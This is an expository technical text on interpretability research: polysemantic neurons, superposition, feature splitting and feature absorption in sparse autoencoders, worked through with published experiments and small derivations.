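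Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models, the Pythia family from EleutherAI. They trained linear probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect features including 21 compound words. One was "social security", which the model receives as two tokens and whose meaning differs from that of its parts. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, those neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but three neurons in one layer all fired on it and otherwise responded to mostly different inputs. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens in the data.

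Pairs of words are well suited to superposition. There are far more common phrases than neurons, and only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so these features never occur together, which removes one source of interference. Gurnee and colleagues also expected a layer that stores phrases this way to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which would keep neurons inactive unless the evidence was strong. They found large weights combined with negative biases mainly in early layers. By contrast, some neurons in middle layers seemed to be monosemantic, including one for French text. In the smallest model, ablating a single French neuron increased the loss on French by 8% and hardly affected other text.

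The evidence for superposition in these early layers is indirect, since nobody counted the features. A probe that needs three neurons doesn't show that a feature is in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could identify from three monosemantic neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. This kind of explanation is less plausible for "social security", because the three neurons each fire on many unrelated phrases.

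If neurons respond to unrelated inputs because there are too few neurons, adding more should help. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this without increasing the number of nonzero weights. In one experiment, a network had to decide whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. They trained a network with eight neurons, split each neuron in two and divided its incoming connections between the halves. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training. The split network reached 88.7% accuracy when they divided the connections at random and 99.4% when they kept each group of inputs together, compared with 78.7% for the original network after the same amount of training.

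The random split is the more useful result, because nobody knows the features of a language model well enough to sort its connections by feature. The gains were largest when there were many features per neuron, as superposition predicts, but stopped growing at about 16 groups for eight neurons. Kong and colleagues also found improvements in image classifiers, but they didn't test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

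### When mixing lowers the loss

Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by letting only one neuron in a layer be active at a time, but neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using the example of a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

Suppose every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has to predict that token from the neuron alone. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

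If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and has no loss there. In the other three quarters, it has to divide its prediction equally between B, C and D, and the loss is $\ln 3$. The average is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two possibilities left, and the average is

$$\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln 2=\ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

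The mixed neuron does better because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. Whether A and B have anything in common makes no difference, since pairing A with C or D gives the same loss. If the four features were French, Korean, DNA and HTTP requests, this objective would not favour pairing French with Korean.

The result depends on how common the features are. If A were present on half of all inputs, a neuron for A alone would be at least as good as any mixed neuron. But most features are rare, so a neuron has to respond to many of them to fire on close to half of the inputs. The effect is probably weaker in an ordinary network, where many neurons are active at once and their activations can vary in strength.

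It also depends on the loss function. Suppose we instead score the model by squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The neuron for A then has an average error of $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$, the same as the neuron for A and B. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture won't make all its neurons monosemantic, because language models train on cross-entropy. An SAE trains on squared error, which doesn't favor mixing features in the same way, but its latents can still mix them for other reasons. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that latents combine features that often occur together, whereas superposition in neurons works best for features that rarely do.

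### Accidents of training

When mixed and unmixed solutions have the same loss, the details of training can determine which one a network learns. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. They then presented each feature in turn and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same squared-error loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two.

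The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases at about −1. On this task, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, without a higher loss. On a harder task, where the network had to compute the absolute values of the features, a negative starting bias wasn't enough by itself. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to many features. It's also unclear whether the method would work for language models, since the mixed solution may have the lower loss with cross-entropy.

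Mixing can also start with the random weights that a network has before training. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, studies a small network with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on total activation. Each feature starts with a small random weight on every neuron. Training strengthens these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount, so large weights grow and small ones disappear. Each feature ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start, and two features can end up on the same neuron.

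Two features may start strongest on the same neuron. With $m$ neurons, the chance of this is $1/m$ for any given pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, a ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

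$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It predicts 64 mixed neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. The expected number falls below one only above 16,384 neurons, so adding neurons is an inefficient remedy. The report suggests changing the course of training instead. One could make two copies of a mixed neuron, halve their outgoing weights, add a little noise and train further, in the hope that each copy will specialise in one feature.

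A commenter objected that the result may depend on the training data, in which no two features ever appear together, so the mixed neurons never cause an error. If features sometimes appeared together, training would favor separating them, and the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall a great deal, perhaps to zero. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this needed testing. The later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, proposed noise in the neurons as another possible cause. According to Shi and colleagues, this work also observed incidental polysemanticity in trained models.

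A neuron that carries one feature with weight +1 and another with weight −1 could result from either superposition or chance. In the earlier example, sharing saved a dimension, but the same weights can also arise when the network has dimensions to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether researchers can tell the two causes apart without knowing what happened during training. Toy models show that both causes are possible, but Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

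### One word with two meanings

Researchers may sometimes be wrong to call a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron fires for "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers, it could be combining two concepts, or it could be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences, covering all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning.

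In all nine transformers that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. To measure the size of the effect, they divided the gap between these two conditions by the gap between the most and least similar conditions. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers, as one would expect if the activations represent the word at first and gradually come to represent its meaning. For the word vectors that enter the models, before the first layer, the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.88. Ait Hou and Hwa think this shows that the effect isn't simply inherited from the input, but the GPT-2 numbers seem to me to fit inheritance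 quite well.

When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that most reliably detected each word. They also report that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word. But they had built the dataset from ambiguous words, so that figure is weak evidence about ordinary text.

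SAEs didn't remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words, depending on the model and layer, responded about equally to both meanings. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such latents as monosemantic for a word form rather than a concept. That may be right for a latent that fires only on "bank", but a latent can respond equally to both meanings without representing the word, as a latent for nouns would.

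Their main example, latent 5132 in one GPT-2 dictionary, responds about equally to both meanings of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is clearly wrong. The 232 words don't share a form, so the latent must respond to something other than a particular word. The 18% to 36% are latents that don't distinguish the meanings of these words, and perhaps only some of them detect particular words. The evidence for neurons is better because Ait Hou and Hwa also selected neurons that fired reliably and specifically for one word, without using its meanings in the selection. Of these neurons, 67.3% responded about equally to both meanings and only 0.1% responded clearly more to one.

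They accept that a neuron for the word "bank" may be useful before the model has determined which meaning applies, but they don't think it should count as evidence of superposition, where the model compresses two concepts into one neuron.

### What counts as unrelated

The two meanings of "bank" count as one thing if we sort by word and as two if we sort by meaning. Similar questions come up for other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, but these accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so the neuron responded to titles in general and their original category was too narrow. Another neuron seemed to respond to hockey players but turned out to respond to Canadian things. Someone who saw only a goalkeeper's name and a Canadian place name might well have called it polysemantic. In the list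 for the ResNet-50 neuron, clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, although the birds are harder to fit into the same category.

A network might also use a property that people have no word for, so failing to think of a common theme doesn't prove that there is none. But it is also easy to imagine a theme that isn't there, since with enough imagination one can find something in common between any two things. A proposed theme should predict which new inputs will activate the neuron and which similar-looking inputs won't. Olah and colleagues searched for a quality that cats and cars shared, but found no sign of one in the images they generated.

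Later layers also provide evidence. If they treat all of a neuron's triggers alike, the network is using the group as a category, even if people have no name for it. If they combine the neuron with others to tell the triggers apart, as the three "social security" neurons would allow, the network probably isn't using the group as a category.

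## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

The size of the dictionary also affects whether a group of inputs counts as one category or several. A small dictionary may have a single latent for text about mathematics, while a larger one trained on the same layer has separate latents for algebra and geometry and none for mathematics in general. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It is a problem for anyone hoping to find canonical units, because a unit that splits when the dictionary grows isn't indivisible, and choosing one dictionary size over another requires a justification.

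### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors and compared three of them, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of other symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

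In the smallest dictionary, the base64 latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the middle one, three latents together cover the same tokens, with one firing mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two make much the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent raises the probability of another digit far less. The tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into a single token, so whatever follows a token with one digit is almost certainly not a digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the model predict even a random string.

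The third latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text rather than other data, such as images. To check, the researchers decoded the top-activating examples of all three latents. Base64 turns every three characters of text into four symbols, so decoding has to start at the right symbol, and they looked for the stretch that gave the most printable characters. The examples for the third latent contained readable text, and none of the examples for the other two did. This supports the label for strong activations but provides little evidence about weak ones. The three labels also overlap, since "ICAgICAg" consists entirely of letters, so each label describes only what its latent mostly fires on.

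Bricken and colleagues traced the latents for technical writing across dictionaries of different sizes. They linked two latents from different dictionaries if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where one of them fired. Some latents split on the way to a larger dictionary, while others merged to form a new latent, so the links did not form a family tree in which each fine latent descends from one coarse latent.

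The finer latents also have different effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest of the three, a latent for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". SAE training uses only the activation vectors, not the model's predictions, so these differences in the predictions are good evidence that the distinctions between latents are real.

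Splitting may also explain some odd latents in small dictionaries. Several fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These are odd because the model doesn't need neurons to learn what usually follows a given token. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P", each with a different context and a different effect on the output, so the single "P" latent looks like a blend of these.

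*Towards Monosemanticity* reconciles splitting with its conjecture about true features by supposing that many features lie in clusters of nearly parallel directions and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. If so, a small dictionary would be a fair summary of a large one, and splitting would eventually stop. The base64 case is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with splitting that never stops.

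### Splits and new concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained much larger dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Many of the latents never became useful. The researchers called a latent dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
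|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents show ordinary splitting, since the eleven are close to the original in direction and cover narrower topics. But the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents that have no nearby counterpart in the smallest. A larger dictionary can therefore both split existing latents and cover subjects that a smaller one misses.

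How often a concept appears in the training data helps to explain whether it gets a latent. Chemical elements that appear often almost always have one, and elements that appear rarely do not. To decide whether a concept had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt naming it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. They tested elements, cities, animals and foods this way, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

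Concepts in all four categories reached a 50% chance of having a latent at a similar frequency, which was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, this was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

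These counts are approximate. The researchers measured frequency by searching for the name with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. The definition of a dead latent matters more, because some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may only fire rarely. A latent that fired at random on one token in 12 million would have a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. The dictionary can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

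The rule is still useful for thinking about splitting, because it suggests that a small dictionary leaves out fine distinctions partly for lack of room. It doesn't indicate a size at which a dictionary is complete, and rarer concepts keep appearing as the number of live latents grows.

### Measuring a split

In all these examples, someone had to notice that several latents belonged together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured splitting with a task where the right answer is always known, identifying the first letter of a token. Its main dictionaries came from Google's Gemma Scope collection.

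They used a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that uses only *k* latents. To choose the latents, they trained a probe on the whole dictionary with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and kept the *k* latents with the largest weights. They then trained a new probe on only those latents and computed its F1 score for each *k* from 1 to 15. The score should barely change from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 if one latent captures the property, but jump if two latents each capture part of it.

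In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on Gemma's first layer, two latents matched a probe for tokens that start with L. Latent 7112 fires on a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on an uppercase "L". Using both latents instead of one raised the F1 score markedly, whereas adding a second latent for the letter N left the score about level. In clear cases of splitting, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1, and Chanin and colleagues counted any rise above 0.03 as a split. By this measure, dictionaries with a lower L0 split letters more often.

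To see what a threshold of 0.03 means, suppose that two latents never fire by mistake and that together they cover every token that starts with L. If the first covers a share $r$ of these tokens, its F1 score alone is $2r/(1+r)$, and adding the second raises the score to 1. The rise is

$$1-\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

which exceeds 0.03 if the second latent covers more than about 6% of the tokens. The measure can therefore detect quite lopsided splits.

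The measure does worse when a split has many equal parts. If a hundred latents each covered 1% of the tokens, the first would have an F1 score of 0.020 and the first two together 0.039. That increase is below the threshold, so the measure would detect no split, even in the dictionary with the most splitting. The method also needs labels, so it can only find splits in properties that researchers already had in mind, and it would not have revealed the third base64 latent.

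Chanin and colleagues don't consider a split like the one for L a defect, because both latents are easy to identify and the finer pair may suit some purposes. They worry more about feature absorption, in which a general latent remains but doesn't activate on some cases that a specific latent covers.

### Why a general latent and a specific one can't coexist

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why training discourages a large dictionary from keeping its base64 latent and adding others for digits and letters, regardless of what the network itself does. In such a dictionary, a string of digits would activate two latents, one general and one specific.

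Dorrell's theory uses the usual SAE loss, which is reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, with the penalty's coefficient written as $2\lambda$ for convenience. The directions still have length one, but the theory has no encoder, so the latents can take any nonnegative activations $f_i$ on each input. Dorrell asked what must be true of a solution that no small change can improve.

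Take a dictionary in which latent $a$ fires on all dogs and latent $b$ on labradors only, with an angle $\theta$ between the directions they write. Now make a small change, of size $\varepsilon$. On every labrador, lower the activation of $a$ by $\varepsilon f_b$, and tilt the direction of $b$ slightly towards that of $a$, so that $b$ writes what $a$ no longer does. The reconstruction stays the same. The vector that $b$ has to write is now longer by a factor of about $1+\varepsilon\cos\theta$, so the activation of $b$ rises by about $\varepsilon f_b\cos\theta$. The total activation has therefore changed by

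$$-\varepsilon f_b+\varepsilon f_b\cos\theta=-\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)f_b .$$

This lowers the loss unless $\cos\theta=1$, in which case the two latents write in the same direction and one is redundant. So the original dictionary wasn't optimal.

The change works because $a$ is active on every labrador and has some activation to give up. If $b$ sometimes fired while $a$ was off, the same change would push the activation of $a$ below zero, which the SAE doesn't allow. One could repair this by raising $a$ by a constant on every input and letting the decoder's constant vector cancel the effect, but that costs extra activation everywhere. Write $M_b$ for the highest activation that $b$ reaches while $a$ is off, and $\bar f_b$ for its average over all inputs, including those where it is silent. The repair costs $\varepsilon M_b$ per input and the saving is $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)\bar f_b$.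 The pair can survive only if

$$M_b\ \ge\ (1-\cos\theta)\,\bar f_b .$$

For labradors and dogs, $M_b$ is zero, so the pair fails. In general, a latent that fires only while another is active is not optimal. Separate latents for labradors, poodles and the other breeds pass the test because each fires while the rest are inactive. Splitting therefore replaces a parent latent and its children, which can't coexist, with the children alone.

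Two rare, unrelated features also pass easily. When one is absent, the other still takes its full range of values, so $M_b$ is far above the average. Even strongly correlated features can pass, provided that each sometimes reaches its extremes without the other. A pair also fails if its two latents are never off together and their directions are close, because the latents then explain much the same data and merging them lowers the loss. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on small artificial datasets of these kinds, for a range of angles. The latents mixed up the two features only where the theory predicted it.

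On this account, the larger dictionary's lack of a general base64 latent is no evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature, because a dictionary trained with this loss would tend to lose that latent whether or not the network had the feature.

### The condition in real dictionaries

Dorrell then checked whether real SAEs satisfy the condition. He ran a dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the web text the dictionary was trained on. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs he tested when he included rarer latents.

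The result is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the test is easy to pass. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, always at a level of 1. Its average activation is 0.01, and $1-\cos\theta$ is never more than 2, so the latent only has to reach 0.02 on one token where the other is inactive. A labrador latent would pass if it fired on a single cat. The experiment therefore rules out strict hierarchies among the more active latents in these dictionaries, but there may be many near hierarchies.

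However, Dorrell found that the same dictionary can fail the test on layers and texts it wasn't trained on. It broke the condition for 146 pairs on layer 4, 22 on layer 6 and three on layer 10. There were also violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. In one French case, the parent was a latent that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". Nearly every word in French text is foreign to English, so a latent for a point of grammar fired only while the foreign-word latent was active. On English text, the same kind of grammar latent almost always fires without it.

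He proposes the condition as a quick way to tell that a dictionary no longer fits the data. A violation seems to be a reliable warning, but the absence of violations is weak evidence of a good fit. Layers 7 and 9 produced no violations, even though the dictionary left 30% and 25% of the variance in their activation vectors unexplained, compared with 14% on its own layer.

### How far splitting can go

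The condition explains what happens to hierarchies in a dictionary of a given size. A different argument, which doesn't require a hierarchy, applies when latents are plentiful. Suppose the SAE rebuilds an activation vector from two latents at right angles, with activations 3 and 4. The penalty is proportional to their sum, 7. A third latent that points in the same direction as the vector could rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. As long as there are spare latents, the SAE can lower the penalty by replacing any combination of two latents with one that points in the combined direction.

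If splitting continues to its limit, each activation vector activates at most one latent, which points exactly at it. Vectors can share a latent only if they lie on the same *ray*, a straight line outwards from the decoder's constant vector. Dorrell, building on work by Bach and colleagues, shows that one latent per ray is the best possible solution when dictionary size is unlimited. Vectors within a distance $\lambda$ of the constant vector need no latent.

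In theory, feature splitting eventually stops, at a point that depends on the shape of the data. In one experiment, a dictionary of 30 latents was trained on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Data along a single line need at most two. The activation vectors of a language model are unlikely to be arranged so simply. If nearly every vector lies on its own ray, the ideal dictionary has nearly as many latents as there are vectors, and has memorised the data instead of explaining them.

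A more practical criterion for dictionaries of realistic size is based on reconstruction error. A new latent can lower the loss if some vector's error is longer than $\lambda$, so splitting is over once no vector has an error that long and the solution is otherwise stable. A stronger sparsity penalty makes this condition easier to meet, so the point where splitting ends depends partly on a setting the researcher picks.

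### What the encoder prevents

A real SAE has to compute each latent's activation from the activation vector with one dot product, a bias and a ReLU, so each latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary and nothing on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which concepts such latents can separate from the rest of the data in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

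Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of all activation vectors to which it applies. A single latent can pick out the concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates those vectors from all others. Requiring several ReLU latents to fire together allows more complicated shapes, but the resulting region is always convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. So if a vector outside the concept lies between two vectors in it, no such combination can include both and exclude the one between them. The researchers conclude that splitting isn't a universal remedy, especially when a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of its parent concept.

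The same geometry limits the one-latent-per-ray solution. If three activation vectors lie on different rays and one is the midpoint of the other two, any latent that fires on the midpoint must also fire on at least one of the others, because a latent fires only on one side of a flat boundary, and if both endpoints are on the other side, so is the midpoint. A ReLU encoder therefore can't always provide a latent that fires on one ray alone, as the theory requires, and splitting in real SAEs may stop before it reaches one latent per ray.

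Dorrell acknowledges this gap. His conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies them may not be optimal. The loss he studies penalises the sum of activations, whereas TopK and JumpReLU SAEs achieve sparsity in other ways. The geometric results are similarly limited, because whether a latent fires in a TopK SAE also depends on the other latents, and the region where it fires need not be convex. The theory is best read as an account of which solutions the loss favours, and how closely a particular SAE approaches them is an empirical question.

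### Features that vary continuously

Some properties don't divide into natural parts the way dogs divide into breeds. The time of day, for example, changes smoothly and repeats every 24 hours, so a network might represent it as a position on a circle. A circle occupies two dimensions, so a dictionary needs several latents to cover it.

Suppose that it uses $n$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle, with only the nearest one active at a time. The worst case is a point halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The latent can reproduce the part of the vector that lies along its own direction. The remainder has a squared length, relative to that of the whole vector, of

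$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right).$$

The error is 0.5 for four latents, 0.15 for eight and 0.04 for sixteen. Once $n$ is fairly large, each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. The error keeps falling but never reaches zero, so no $n$ is a natural place to stop.

Allowing two active latents removes the error altogether, since any point on the circle is a combination of the two directions on either side of it. Four latents are then enough for a perfect reconstruction. But splitting still pays, because the closer the two directions are to the point, the less total activation they need. For a circle of radius 1, the figures are:

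| Latents | Worst squared error, one latent active | Average total activation, two latents active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 1.003 |

With the penalty included, the best reconstruction falls slightly short of the circle. Between two neighbouring directions, the error has length $\lambda/\cos(\pi/n)$. This is greater than $\lambda$ for every finite $n$, so by Dorrell's criterion another latent would always lower the loss.

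The last column shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same pattern for SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on a circle. A *manifold* here is a smooth shape, such as a circle or a curved surface. The latents divided the circle into arcs, which the paper calls *tiling*, but this reduced the loss only slightly. The paper raises the possibility that an SAE will use latents for tiling instead of for rarer features.

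Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the circular feature is present on 1% of inputs. Going from 16 latents to 32 lowers the average activation by about 0.01, which reduces the loss by roughly 0.00002 per input. The sixteen extra latents could instead represent sixteen new features, each of length 1, and each latent would then lower the loss by about 0.81 whenever its feature occurs. The two options break even if each new feature occurs on about 1.5 inputs in a million. In a small dictionary, many features more common than that still have no latent, so they should come first. But in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was less than one mention in 12 million tokens, well below the break-even point. If these assumptions are roughly right, a dictionary that large would lower its loss more by splitting common continuous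 features into finer arcs than by adding its next new concept.

Tiling also occurs beyond the toy circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that several kinds of SAE don't represent continuous concepts compactly. Each latent responds to a limited region, its activation changes smoothly across that region, and the regions of different latents overlap. How the latents divide the space also depends on the type of SAE. TopK latents tend to divide it by angle, whereas latents trained with a penalty on total activation tend to divide it with flat boundaries. This suggests that the pieces aren't features of the network, since the borders of such features shouldn't depend on which SAE is used to find them.

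Labels for such latents can be accurate but misleading. For example, a latent that fires between two and four in the afternoon would get a clear label and a high score, and a larger dictionary might split it into two latents with equally clear labels. But no single latent in either dictionary would show that the network represents time as a circle. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, only the whole group of latents that tile a manifold captures its geometry, so researchers would have to find the group before they could identify the feature.

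## When a specific feature absorbs a general one

When a latent splits cleanly, for example into one for lowercase L and one for uppercase L, every case still has a latent that covers it. *Feature absorption* leaves gaps in what the general latent covers. These gaps are hard to notice because the general latent remains and the inputs that activate it fit its label. On the inputs it misses, a more specific latent fires instead, and the direction it writes includes the general feature's direction.

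Chanin and colleagues introduced the term "absorption" in their study of first letters. They also produced the effect in a very simple artificial dataset whose true features are known.

### A toy model with four features

Each input in this dataset is a vector with 50 coordinates, built from four features. The features' directions are at right angles to each other, and each feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three is present in 5%. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents, as many as there are features.

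When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent fired on one feature and wrote that feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Feature 1 was still present on 5% of inputs, but now only on inputs that also contained feature 0. This makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, just as every token for the word "short" also starts with S. The SAE now learned the following:

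| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | Feature 0 |
| Child's latent | Feature 1 is present | Features 0 and 1 together |
| Other two latents | Their own feature is present | Their own feature |

The encoder of the parent's latent has learned a negative weight on the child's direction, which cancels the parent's contribution whenever the child is present. As a result, the latent misses one in five occurrences of feature 0. Its decoder direction still matches feature 0 exactly, so someone who checked only that direction, or only the inputs on which the latent fires, would not notice the problem.

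### Why merging lowers the loss

Take an input that contains both parent and child. Two separate latents would each be active at 1, for a total activation of 2. A single latent could write the sum of the two directions instead. Its own direction has length one and points halfway between them, so it needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, the diagonal of a unit square. Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the average total activation for the pair is

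$$\text{separate: } 0.20\cdot 1+0.05\cdot 2=0.30,\qquad \text{merged: } 0.20\cdot 1+0.05\cdot\sqrt2\approx 0.27 .$$

The sparsity penalty is proportional to this total, so the merged solution has the lower loss.

This calculation simplifies the published proof, in which the child's latent can take over any share $\delta$ of the parent's content, from none to all of it. The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, so the merged latent can write both features at an activation of 1, and the average falls to 0.25 instead of 0.27. With directions of length one, an input with both features costs

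$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to √2 at $\delta=1$. No intermediate degree of absorption is a resting point. Dorrell's theory, which says that a latent can't survive if it fires only while another is active, reaches the same conclusion by a more general route.

TopK SAEs have no penalty on total activation, but merging a parent feature into its child's latent still helps them because it frees one of the *k* active latents. Chanin and colleagues tested this with twelve features and an SAE allowed an average of two active latents per input. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. Inputs therefore had an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the SAE needs an average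 of only 1.90 active latents, and it learned a clear absorption pattern of this kind.

In real networks, features vary in strength and hierarchies have exceptions. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, its latent was no longer always silent when the child was present. With both features at strength 1, it fired at 0.22, apparently correcting the fixed mixture that the child's latent outputs. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, it didn't fire at all. In another version, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. They call these cases *partial absorption*.

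### The word "short"

The researchers looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by giving it a few words with their first letters and then asking for the first letter of a new word. They compared the SAE's latents with a linear probe trained to recognise that letter.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

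The direction that latent 1085 writes has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is, so it adds about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other words.

The researchers used two ablations to test whether the model uses this component. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, whereas removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. But latent 1085 might only identify the word, and later layers could then compute the letter from that. For the second ablation, the researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's output before ablating the latent. Ablating it no longer had a significant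 effect, so the model was relying on the S component and not on the rest of the latent's information about "short".

Neither latent's top-activating examples would reveal this. Those of latent 6510 are words that start with S, and those of latent 1085 are forms of "short", which don't suggest that it also carries spelling information. The gap matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour, where a latent that works on every example checked could still fail to activate on a particular kind of case.

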